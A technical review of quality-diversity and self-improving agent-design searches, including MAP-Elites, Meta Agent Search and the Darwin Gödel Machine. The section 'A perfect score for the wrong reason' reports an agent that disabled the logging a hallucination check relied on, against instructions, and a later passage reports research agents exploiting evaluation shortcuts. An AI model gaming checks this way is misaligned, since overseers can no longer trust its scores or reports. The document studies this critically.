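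Mouret and Clune's evidence is mixed on whether MAP-Elites finds a better top design than other methods. Over 20 runs on the image task, it found better networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone. With the soft robots, its best designs were not significantly better than those of the two rival methods, although it covered far more of the grid. Mouret and Clune called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo all the experiments. They posted it early because other researchers were already using the algorithm.

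Later work suggests that long lines of descent are not always needed. Lim and colleagues tested many more designs per generation while keeping the total number of evaluations fixed, so the search ran for only about a hundredth as many generations and lines of descent were much shorter. The final QD-scores on four simulated walking tasks and two standard mathematical functions did not change significantly. Those tasks may have needed few stepping stones, and a more deceptive problem might give a different result.

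A parent from another cell can also help for a simpler reason. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that elites from different niches tend to share much of their underlying construction, even when they behave very differently. If so, altering any elite is a better start than building a design from scratch, whether or not that elite is a stepping stone in the stronger sense of opening an otherwise closed route.

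### From robots to programs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) adapted this kind of archive to programs written by language models. It takes a parent program and several others as inspiration from a database, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. A Gemini model proposes edits to the parent, and the system scores the edited program with automatic tests, then adds it to the database. AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms rather than agents, but a search over agent designs uses much the same loop. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

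This success came from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the archive contributed. Novikov and colleagues say only that the database is inspired by MAP-Elites and island models, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as examples of the features involved.

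*GAE* (2026) explains that OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, admits a new program only if it beats the program already in its cell. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for document-retrieval algorithms, uses code length as one axis and edit distance from the rest of the population as the other. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Padding the code or renaming its variables could therefore move a program into an empty cell, where it faces no competition. Edit distance also depends on the current population, so the same program could belong in different cells early and late in a run.

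In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), MAP-Elites determines only which five programs the model is given as inspiration, and the current best is always among them. A separate island method chooses the program to modify. One of the three MAP-Elites descriptors is performance itself, so a weak program no longer has to compete with a strong one, which works against the aim of keeping the best of each kind.

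*CodeEvolve* (2025) tested the archive rule by comparing two versions of MAP-Elites with a plain population of limited size, which admitted a newcomer only if it scored higher than the worst current member. The system surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with MAP-Elites. The better of the two versions divided the feature space around a fixed number of points instead of using a regular grid. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) proposed this method because the number of cells in a regular grid grows exponentially with the number of features. A seventh feature with five values would have increased the walking robot's grid from 15,625 cells to 78,125.

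### Choosing the cell before writing the design

Random changes reach a particular cell of the grid only by chance, but a language model can be told which cell to aim for. In *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024) gave a model a list of elites with their scores, features and parameters. They then gave it the features of an empty cell and a target score about 20% above the best on the list, and asked it to fill in the parameters. In most of their tests, which included mathematical functions and simulated robots, this method did better than ordinary MAP-Elites, especially at finding high-scoring regions.

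Such a method explicitly prompts the model for designs at the extremes of a grid. If the cell for zero calls and 100% declined is empty, the program will eventually prompt the model for a design to fill it, whether or not the design would be useful.

CycleQD, a system for merging language models that act as agents, uses task scores as the axes, which avoids arbitrary features. In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) started with three versions of a small Llama model, one each for coding, operating-system tasks and database queries. The search combined the models' parameters but did not change the software around them, so it was not a search over agent designs in the sense used here.

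CycleQD keeps three archives, one for each of three task scores. In the coding archive, a model's other two scores determine its cell, and each cell keeps the model with the highest coding score. The other two archives work the same way, each using a different score to choose the best model. The two scores that determine the cell are each divided into 15 intervals, so an archive has 225 cells, with room for one model each. The search works on the archives in turn, but every new model competes for a place in all three.

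A model that is poor at databases and operating systems can therefore survive as the best coder of its kind. Kuroki and colleagues want to keep such models because a temporary weakness may disappear in later merges. But CycleQD is more likely to choose parents that score well on all three tasks, so a specialist that is weak on the other tasks keeps its cell but rarely becomes a parent. At the end, CycleQD merges the top model from each archive into one. The merged model's average score across the three tasks matched that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that may have been much larger.

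### Why a sensible descriptor can fail

Cully and colleagues also tested their method on a robot arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin, using the gripper's final position as the descriptor. In 12 of 14 damage scenarios, the arm always reached the bin. In the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs, and failed in the rest because the archive lacked the postures that would have worked. Of all the postures that put the gripper in a given position, the grid kept only the one that bent the joints most evenly. Cully and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the choice of descriptor. That choice mattered less for the walking robot, where even six features drawn at random from a list of 63 gave similar results.

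A descriptor can also separate items that differ only superficially. *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward et al., 2026) evolves math problems for training a language model and sorts them by setting, such as professional, economic or recreational. A problem's score is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it, so the score is highest when the model succeeds half the time. In each round, the program picks a setting whose current problem scores poorly and has the model rewrite a higher-scoring problem to fit that setting.

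One example problem is to find how long a fog bank takes to cross a city 72 miles wide if it moves 9 miles every 256 minutes. The rewrite changes the city to an experimental field and the miles to kilometers. It counts as a scientific problem rather than an environmental one, but the calculation and the answer, 2,048 minutes, are the same. A filter rejects rewrites whose wording is too close to the original, but a rewrite can pass it without changing the mathematics. Another of the system's operations does change the mathematics, for instance by making the fog slow down along the way. But the grid records only the setting, so the new problem competes with the old one for the same cell.

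Classifying agents by their number of model calls has a similar weakness. A design that calls the model ten times and ignores nine of the replies could count as a different kind of agent from one that calls it once, while giving the same answers.

Language models can also propose the descriptors themselves. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) had GPT-4o do this for four tasks with a simulated robot arm. They warn that it is easy to get a descriptor that seems relevant, but that a good one must both lead the search to new solutions and separate solutions in a way that is useful later.

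These aims can conflict. For grasping a mug, the gripper's position at first contact describes well how two grasps differ, but it is a poor guide early in the search, when few motions succeed and there is little to build on. The gripper's starting position is available for every motion, so the grid fills quickly, but two starting positions may lead to much the same grasp. Garrabé and colleagues call descriptors that capture differences in approach "describing" and those that fill the grid quickly and help the search find successes "driving".

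Their solution is to use many descriptors at once. The language model proposes four moments in a motion and four quantities to measure, which gives up to 16 combinations, each with its own grid. A new motion competes in every grid, and all the grids supply parents. The researchers compared this with a single descriptor proposed by the language model and with one written by experts. For each archive, they counted the successful motions and the cells those motions filled in the experts' grid. The table gives both counts, averaged over five runs, with successful motions first.

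| Task | Expert descriptor | One proposed descriptor | Many proposed descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 6 / 6 | 145 / 141 | 403 / 376 |
| Open a drawer | 113 / 113 | 110 / 97 | 2,720 / 334 |
| Turn on a faucet | 85 / 85 | 7,932 / 85 | 13,492 / 85 |
| Push a mug | 110 / 110 | 4,028 / 138 | 85,518 / 141 |

The size of an archive is a poor measure of its variety. In the pushing task, 85,518 successful motions filled 141 cells, while an archive a twentieth the size filled 138. The many-descriptor method had a clear advantage in the grasping and drawer tasks, although its results varied widely between runs. It also generated several fitness functions and kept the most productive one, so the descriptors may not account for the whole gain.

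On three of the four tasks, searching with the experts' descriptor filled fewer cells of the experts' own grid than the many-descriptor method did. Garrabé and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of early successes and expect the search with the experts' descriptor to overtake the many-descriptor method in runs longer than their 50 generations.

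## Meta Agent Search: asking a language model for new agents

Hu and colleagues built Meta Agent Search to show that a language model can invent agent designs. The program gives the model every design in the archive and prompts it for one that is "interestingly new". The program has no behavior descriptor and never measures how much a new design differs from earlier ones, so the model that writes a design also determines whether it is new enough.

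### How the search works

Hu and colleagues first wrote a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles basic tasks such as sending prompts and reading replies, so the meta agent only has to write one function that takes a question and returns an answer. This function can call a language model any number of times, give each call a different role, and compare or combine the replies.

The archive starts with designs by human researchers. For the logic puzzles, there were five of these seeds:

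- Chain of thought has the model reason step by step before answering.
- Self-consistency collects several such answers and combines them.
- Self-refine has the model criticize and revise its own answer.
- Debate has several copies of the model argue in different roles.
- Quality-Diversity collects deliberately different answers and combines them. Despite its name, it is an agent and not a search over designs.

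The other benchmarks had two more seeds, one that states the relevant principles before answering and one that first picks an expert role for the model. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. The program puts the whole archive, including the scores, into a prompt. The meta agent describes an idea, names it and writes the code.
2. The meta agent reviews its draft for novelty, mistakes and possible improvements. If it finds the idea uninteresting, it must propose another.
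3. It reviews the code once more.
4. The program tests the design on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent can try to repair it up to five times.
5. The program adds the design and its score to the archive, however low the score.

The program doesn't choose a parent or delete weak designs, so diversity can come only from the prompt. Hu and colleagues describe both reviews as checks on novelty, but their published prompt for the second covers only coding errors.

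### Novelty as an instruction

The main prompt tells the meta agent to maximize the score by proposing interestingly new agents. It also tells it to look for stepping stones in the archive, draw on academic papers, and "THINK OUTSIDE THE BOX".

A novelty score can reward the wrong thing, but anyone can recompute it and see what it rewarded. With an instruction to seek novelty, the archive doesn't show whether the meta agent followed it as closely in iteration 20 as in iteration 2, or whether it changed anything. Repeating the search without the instruction would be a simple ablation, but the paper doesn't include one.

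The meta agent can also satisfy the instruction superficially. One of its designs, the Verified Multimodal Agent, asks for a "visual representation" of a math problem, checks it, and then uses it to solve the problem. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which handles only text, so the representation was also text. The step may still help, but it is less novel than the agent's name suggests. Two of the three best math agents were the Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop and the Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop, whose names suggest closely related designs.

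### The results from 2024

The meta agent ran on GPT-4o and the agents it designed ran on GPT-3.5, so the scores are now of historical interest. Hu and colleagues ran 30 iterations on each of four benchmarks, at about $300 per benchmark. The benchmarks were DROP (reading comprehension), MGSM (school math problems in several languages), MMLU (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The table also includes a variant that started with an empty archive.

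| Benchmark | Best hand-made design | Search starting from seeds | Search starting empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are large. On MMLU and GPQA, the confidence intervals of the search and the best hand-made design overlap.

Starting with an empty archive gave a much better result on math. Hu and colleagues suggest that the meta agent explored more widely without ready-made patterns. But the search didn't really start from nothing, because GPT-4o had learned about techniques such as chain of thought in training, and the prompt encouraged it to use the literature.

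On the logic puzzles, the best discovered design solved 13.7% of the test questions, compared with 8.0% for the best seed. This comparison somewhat overstates the search's advantage, because Hu and colleagues tested every discovered design on those same questions and picked the top three by score.

Hu and colleagues trace the winning design back through the archive to show how earlier designs served as stepping stones. In iteration 3, the meta agent wrote an agent that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best. In iterations 5, 11 and 12, it introduced varied feedback, feedback from experts on particular traits, and simulated human feedback. According to the paper, these ideas didn't score well at first, but the best design later combined them.

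That design writes five candidate programs and keeps those that solve at least one example. A simulated human and three experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity then comment on each program. The agent revises each one three times and bases its answer on the best three programs. Answering one question takes up to 41 model calls.

The published code also contains an apparent mistake. To avoid repetition, it splits the feedback into words and stores one copy of each in a data structure that doesn't preserve their order. The model that revises the program therefore receives jumbled words, yet this design still scored highest. The feedback ideas can be traced through the archive's history, but it would take an ablation to show that they were useful.

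### Showing all, some or none of the past designs

El and colleagues compared what the meta agent sees, which also tests whether it benefits from earlier designs at all. They closely followed Hu and colleagues' setup, with GPT-4o writing agents for GPT-3.5, seven seed designs, four benchmarks and 30 iterations. Showing the meta agent all earlier designs reproduces the original system, while showing it only the seed designs makes each new design an independent attempt.

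In each run, they picked the agent with the highest training score and tested it on held-out questions. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Benchmark | Best seed | All designs | Seeds only | Best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

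The low average for showing all designs comes mostly from MGSM. Without it, the averages are 55.9 for all designs, 57.2 for seeds only and 55.8 for the best seven, so showing all designs was no worse than showing the best seven. On GPQA, two of the three searches ended up below the best seed.

The meta agent did badly on MGSM when it was given all designs because it wrote many poor agents, though the results varied widely between runs. Its fifteen best agents had an average training score of 22.4 points, compared with 39.8 when it was given only the seeds and 42.7 when it was given the best seven designs.

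The original success was also hard to reproduce. El and colleagues' best seeds scored within about a point of Hu and colleagues' best hand-made designs on DROP and MGSM. But with all designs shown to the language model, their searches averaged 41.2 on MGSM, compared with the 53.4 Hu and colleagues reported, and 71.9 on DROP, compared with 79.4. The two teams drew different test questions, and the original runs may have been lucky.

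These results weaken the stepping-stone account. In the seeds-only search, no new design can build on another, yet this search did at least as well as the others. Making thirty independent attempts to improve on the seeds and keeping the best one would explain much of Meta Agent Search's gain. The account may still hold when ancestors are carefully chosen. Showing the best seven designs gave the highest training scores, with the top fifteen agents averaging 53.1 across the benchmarks against 51.2 for seeds only, but this lead disappeared on the test questions.

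El and colleagues did not establish why a larger archive hurts. Perhaps a long prompt full of mediocre code gives the meta agent poor examples to imitate. The request for novelty may also hurt, since each new design has to differ from an archive that grows with every iteration and already contains the obvious good ideas. In the seeds-only search, it has to differ from just seven designs. Showing the meta agent the whole archive without asking for anything new would help separate these explanations.

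More recent evidence suggests that a record of earlier work can help. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models 36 long research and engineering tasks. Partway through a run, they erased an agent's memory and notes but kept its current program, then compared the next version it wrote with the one it wrote with its memory intact. Memory raised the average score for six of the seven models by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some cases, memory instead kept the agent stuck on a mistaken conclusion or at a local optimum.

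Those agents were remembering their own work on a single program, not reading thirty finished designs. In another experiment, closer to El and colleagues' comparison, Li and colleagues gave agents material from a task they had already solved and then set them a new one. Short written lessons helped more than access to all the old files, for all three models tested. So how the designer of a search selects and condenses past work may matter more than how much of it the model sees.

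### Were the agents different from one another?

A varied set of agents could be useful even if none is outstanding, because each could handle the questions it is good at. El and colleagues therefore measured coverage, the share of training questions that at least one agent answered correctly. They pooled the 90 agents from three runs of each method. Average coverage was 94.2% with all designs shown, 95.9% with seeds only and 94.4% with the best seven.

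High coverage is easy to reach on MMLU and GPQA, even when individual agents score much lower, because both are multiple-choice tests with four options. If 90 agents guessed independently, at least one would be right on practically every question. Coverage on GPQA was only 92% to 94%, so the agents must have shared some of their wrong answers. MGSM is more informative because its answers are numbers that are hard to guess. Coverage on MGSM was 89.1% with all designs, 95.3% with seeds only and 93.0% with the best seven.

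The agents differed most, by El and colleagues' similarity measure, when the meta agent saw all designs. That may be partly because this search produced weaker agents and the measure also makes failing agents look unusual, so the result isn't clear evidence that the novelty instruction worked. The seeds-only agents were slightly more varied than those from the best-seven search and performed about as well. El and colleagues conclude that the agents often behaved too much alike to complement one another.

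Showing all designs also made each new agent steadily more expensive to write as the prompt grew, and the resulting agents cost the most to run. Even the cheapest method, showing only the seeds, paid for itself only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions.

These experiments used old models, three short runs per setting, and one family of methods in which a model writes complete designs for answering questions. El and colleagues caution that other kinds of search may behave differently. For example, editing one chosen parent is a different task for a meta agent than inventing a design unlike everything on a list.

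### Does the model supply any variety?

In the seeds-only search, the meta agent starts every iteration from the same prompt, so any variety must come from the model's knowledge and from chance in its output. Several studies from 2026 measured how far the work of AI agents departs from what people have done. They examined machine-learning methods, optimized programs and chip components, so their results are only indirect evidence about agent designs.

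The most detailed measurement is by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*. They collected 327 human entries for six machine-learning tasks, such as recognizing bird species and forecasting the weather. For each task, they divided the human methods into modules and listed the choices people had made for each. They then classified the agents' methods in the same way and counted how many modules of each one differed from the nearest human method.

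Six agents worked on each task, with and without access to human papers and code, and could submit up to ten solutions each time. Of the resulting methods, 45.3% matched a human method in every module and another 28.4% differed in one module. Among methods that fitted the scheme, 95.3% of module choices had already appeared in human work. Only 3.2% of methods, 23 in all, fell outside the human design space, and none ranked in the top quarter for its task.

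The agents also repeated themselves. A typical series of up to ten solutions contained only three or four distinct combinations of choices.

The human design space makes people look more original than the study can show. Yang and colleagues built it from human methods, so every human method in the collection lies inside it by definition. It would be fairer to build the space from older papers and count how many newer methods fall outside it. The scheme also leaves out implementation details, so two methods in the same position may still differ in ways that affect the score.

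One exception suggests that the software around a model, as well as the model itself, affects how unusual an agent's methods are. MLEvolve, a specialized system for discovering machine-learning methods, and Codex, a general coding agent, both ran on GPT 5.5. Only 16.4% of MLEvolve's methods were within one module of a human method, compared with at least 68.1% for every other agent, including Codex. MLEvolve's more unusual methods did not perform better, and it had the worst average rank of the six agents.

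Li and colleagues looked for new ideas in 252 solutions, the best of three from each of seven models on each of 36 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into categories, and the researchers checked by hand every one it had labeled novel. Three passed this check, each using familiar components in an unexpected way. In one, an agent predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the picture was moving and correcting the remaining errors.

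By contrast, 111 solutions stacked several known techniques, and 16 exploited shortcuts in the evaluation. In this collection, a search that rewarded departures from standard practice would therefore have found more than five exploits for every new idea. The hand check removed false claims of novelty but could not recover new ideas that Claude had put in another category. Keeping only the best solutions also excluded any new idea that scored poorly, as a stepping stone to a better design might.

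In *ArchEval*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined weak solutions. They had four agents design chip components and found novelty in one of the 72 code submissions they checked. It was a rule for choosing what to remove from a processor's fast memory when it fills up. A standard rule removes whatever has gone unused for longest. The new rule ignored recent use and chose almost at random, based on memory addresses. It performed 0.91 times as well as the standard rule.

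The agent had written this rule without access to a simulator, so it could not see that the rule performed badly or try to improve it. The count is also uncertain, because each agent made one attempt per task and setting, and Gemma 4 31B, which also powered one of the four competing agents, judged novelty.

A better search might draw more variety out of a model without making its ideas original. *Heuresis* (2026) compared six strategies for AI research agents, including a greedy search, MAP-Elites, and Omni, which comes from open-endedness research. Across 3,222 scored runs in three areas of machine learning, no idea was rated "Original". A few had only minor similarity to earlier work, and only one of these reached the top ten for quality. The strategies could shift the search toward quality, diversity or novelty, but none improved the existing trade-off between quality and novelty. *AI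 Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) had agents generate ideas from shared sets of papers and found that the agents did not substantially widen the range of research.

More variety does not necessarily lead to a better result either. *FML-bench* (2026) compared research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. Agents that settled early on a direction and stayed focused on it tended to do better. However, this depended on the task, as greedy search tended to work better where there were many ways to improve, and broader search where there were few.

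## The Darwin Gödel Machine: keeping every working agent as a possible parent

Meta Agent Search shows a language model the whole archive and asks it for something new, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine picks one archived agent and has that agent modify its own code. Zhang and colleagues keep every child that can still edit code, so even a low-scoring agent can become a parent later. A formula gives agents a higher chance of being picked if they score well or have few children. The preference for agents with few children is the "novelty bonus" that *Hyperagents* later adopted.

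The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), which describes a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about a real coding agent, since a new testing tool, for instance, might help one language model and hinder another. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark score, which is far easier to obtain but can mislead. They added the archive so that the search could return to an earlier agent after reaching a dead end.

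### How an agent writes its successor

The search begins with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In the SWE-bench experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran inside every agent. For Polyglot, Claude wrote the modifications and OpenAI's o3-mini solved the test problems. Each run produced 80 new agents in the following way:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
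2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces the child.
4. The child attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set.
5. The program archives the child if it runs and can edit code, and otherwise discards it.

Only 41 of the 80 agents (51.3%) in the SWE-bench run met this requirement. The larger set on that benchmark had 50 tasks. A child that solved more than 40% of the first 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two attempted another 140. The leading agents therefore had more reliable scores than the rest.

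In step 2, o1 is also given the hidden tests for the failed task, so its proposals could have included the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. Memorized SWE-bench answers also wouldn't have helped on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in that run, yet the best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of it, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

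### The parent formula

Let α be an agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n the number of its children that can edit code. The agent's weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. Its midpoint is a score of 0.5, and the 10 makes it steep. A score of 0.2 gives 0.047, a score of 0.4 gives 0.269, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.5, so an agent that solves half the tasks starts with about ten times the weight of one that solves a fifth of them. The factor never reaches zero. Any archived agent can therefore become a parent, except one with a perfect score, which the program leaves out.

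The second factor, the novelty bonus, halves an agent's weight after one working child and cuts it to a tenth after nine. An agent that scores 0.5 and has nine working children has a weight of 0.05, about the same as the 0.047 of an agent that scores 0.2 and has none.

An invented archive of four agents shows how the factors combine.

| Agent | Score | Working children | Broken children | Weight | Chance |
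|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0.012 | 5% |
| Q | 0.5 | 9 | 4 | 0.050 | 21% |
| R | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.134 | 55% |
| S | 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 0.047 | 19% |

Without the bonus, Q would have a 58% chance of being selected and R 31%. The bonus makes R the most likely choice and gives the worst agents together almost a quarter of the attempts.

### A bonus for neglect

The bonus depends only on how many children an agent has, not on how its design differs from others, so it can reward near-copies. Suppose Q's tenth working child differs from Q only in one code comment and also scores 0.5. Q's weight falls to 0.045, while the copy, which has no children yet, starts at 0.5. The copy is then eleven times as likely as Q to become the next parent, although the two agents are functionally identical. The search can keep using the same design for as long as it keeps producing new copies of it.

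Broken children don't count, so S keeps the full bonus after six failed attempts. This is partly reasonable, because a broken child leaves nothing to build on and S's possibilities remain unexplored. But six failures are also evidence that S is bad at modifying itself. If each attempt had an even chance of producing a working child, six failures in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. The formula doesn't include that evidence, so S is as likely to get a seventh attempt as it was to get its first.

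A working child reduces its parent's weight by the same amount whether it performs very well or barely functions, although *Hyperagents* describes the rule as favoring agents that produce strong descendants.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses the rule in a search over optimization algorithms. In its archive, projects that crash during evaluation can't become parents.

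### Two dips and one useful tool

The best SWE-bench agent got its score from several fairly ordinary improvements. It could view part of a file and replace a particular piece of text, and it tried again if its fix was empty or changed only the tests. After later changes, it also produced several solutions and used another model to choose among them.

Two of this agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that always modified the best agent in the archive would never have built on them, because their higher-scoring parents were also in the archive. Zhang and colleagues present these two cases as evidence for keeping weaker agents as stepping stones.

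They may be right, but a dip in score can also be measurement noise. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, its score on 60 tasks will typically be off by about six percentage points, so some children that seem worse than their parents will be just as good. Even a real dip doesn't show that going through a worse agent was necessary, since a different series of changes might have led to the same design without a dip.

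The lineage also passes through an agent that Zhang and colleagues call node 24, which introduced the text-replacement tool and scored 40.5%. Many later improvements descend from node 24. An earlier agent, node 6, had tried to solve the same problem by giving the old tool modes for editing lines and short pieces of text, and it scored 23.3%.

The gap may be partly due to how the two nodes replace text. In the published code, Node 6's text mode replaces every occurrence of the text it finds, which can damage other parts of a file, while Node 24's tool makes a replacement only if the text occurs exactly once. Zhang and colleagues use the two nodes to argue that a search should try several versions of an idea before giving up on it, which seems sensible.

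The difference between the two tools may be smaller than 17 points, though. Node 24 started from code that could already display part of a file, and node 6 did not. The scores also seem to come from different sets of tasks, because 23.3% is 14 out of 60 and 40.5% is 81 out of 200.

### How good is the evidence for the archive?

Zhang and colleagues compared the three parent-selection rules on both SWE-bench and Polyglot. They also tested a version that kept the archive and the formula for choosing parents but had the starting agent write every modification, so improvements in coding skill couldn't feed back into the search.

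| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent writes all changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Keeping only the latest agent produced little gain on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. One bad modification can spoil such a search, because the damaged agent must then repair itself. Always choosing the best agent as the parent did much better, achieving most of the full method's gain over the starting agent on both benchmarks. The full method also lets weaker agents become parents, and its lead of 8 to 10 points is the evidence for doing so.

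None of these versions removes only the novelty bonus. The one that always chooses the best agent drops the bonus, but it also never chooses any other agent as a parent. Testing whether counting children helps would require a version that picks parents by the sigmoid alone, and the paper doesn't include one.

There were also few repeat runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Always choosing the best agent scored 30.0%, more than four standard deviations lower, so a lucky run of the full system can't explain the gap, though an unlucky run of the reduced version could. The reduced version may well vary more from run to run, because an early lucky score can tie the search to a poor design. Zhang and colleagues report no repeats for any reduced version, or for the full system on SWE-bench.

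The Polyglot scores also come from only 50 tasks, so 38.0% and 30.0% are 19 and 15 solved tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the full system's winner on the complete benchmark, it solved 30.7%. A drop like this is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. It would have been useful to see the reduced versions' winners on the complete benchmark too.

Finally, the versions ran for the same number of iterations, but the full system cost more than twice as much. One SWE-bench run of it took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run that kept only the latest agent, or had the starting agent write all the changes, cost about $10,000. The full system cost more partly because it produced better agents, since working agents go through more tests than broken ones and the better agents tended to be more expensive to run. But for the price of one full run, Zhang and colleagues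 could have run either baseline twice and kept the better result. That probably wouldn't have made the latest-only search competitive, but it might have brought the other baseline closer to the full system.

The discovered designs carried over to some other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude, the SWE-bench winner solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. The Polyglot winner carried over less well. With either version of Claude in place of o3-mini, it scored only a little over one percentage point higher than the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the second is weak evidence at best.

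### A perfect score for the wrong reason

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same search to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes invented a tool call and its result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. The new score, from 0 to 2, measured how well an agent prevented this on three tasks. An automatic check looked for signs of invented tool use in the agent's logs.

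Over 150 iterations, the search produced one design that scored 1.67 by reducing the problem, for instance by removing invented results from the model's output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by changing the logging so that the check had nothing to detect, despite an instruction to leave that part alone. The model could still invent tool use.

This is objective hacking, and the parent rule does not prevent it. The rule uses only a design's score and number of children, and a design that defeats the check scores higher than one that tries to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that cheating was more common when it was not hidden.

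The archive did help after the fact. It recorded the modification that defeated the check, and it still held the design that had left the check intact. A search that stored only its top scorer would have lost that design. People still had to read the record and decide which design to trust.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

If weak agents are kept because they may lead to strong ones, it makes sense to judge agents by how well their descendants perform. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) build a search on this idea in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They argue that a high benchmark score is a poor guide to which agents will lead to better ones, because a mediocre agent may have much stronger descendants than a high-scoring one.

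Their system borrows the word "clade" from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's worth, in their definition, is the expected quality of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. Nobody can know this in advance, so the program estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

estimate = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

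Two invented agents, each with three working children, show the difference from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Agent | Own results | Children's results | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 12 of 20 | 12 of 60 | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| W | 6 of 20 | 33 of 60 | 39 of 80 (49%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose V about six times as often as W, since V has the higher score and both have the same number of children. The newer Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor W. A successful child makes its parent less likely to be chosen again in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but in the Huxley-Gödel Machine it makes the parent and every earlier ancestor more likely to be chosen.

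The program chooses an agent by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution around the pooled success rate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide for a clade with few results and narrow for one with many, so the program sometimes picks a little-tested agent over one with a higher estimate, without a separate bonus for neglected agents. As the budget runs down, the distributions narrow and the search concentrates on the clades with the best results.

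Wang and colleagues also separate testing from modification. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new agent takes a whole batch of tests, even if it fails the early ones. Their program instead assigns one test at a time, mostly to agents that have done well so far. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests run, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

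Pooling has a drawback for finding stepping stones. An agent without children has only its own score, so the estimate can't reflect its promise as a parent until the search has produced descendants from it. If the first few do badly, they lower the estimate further, even though solving a deceptive problem may require a long series of bad designs. The estimate is also an average, while the stated goal is to find the single best descendant. Testing good agents more often moves the average only partway toward the best descendant's score.

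### Do benchmark scores mislead the search?

To test their criticism, Wang and colleagues used finished searches to measure how well different estimates of an agent's promise correlated with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and for SICA, an earlier self-improving agent that always modifies the best version so far, they used the agent's own benchmark score. For their own system they used the pooled estimate, but left out the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant, since including those would have given away the answer. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. In the weighted figures, agents with more test results count more.

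| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

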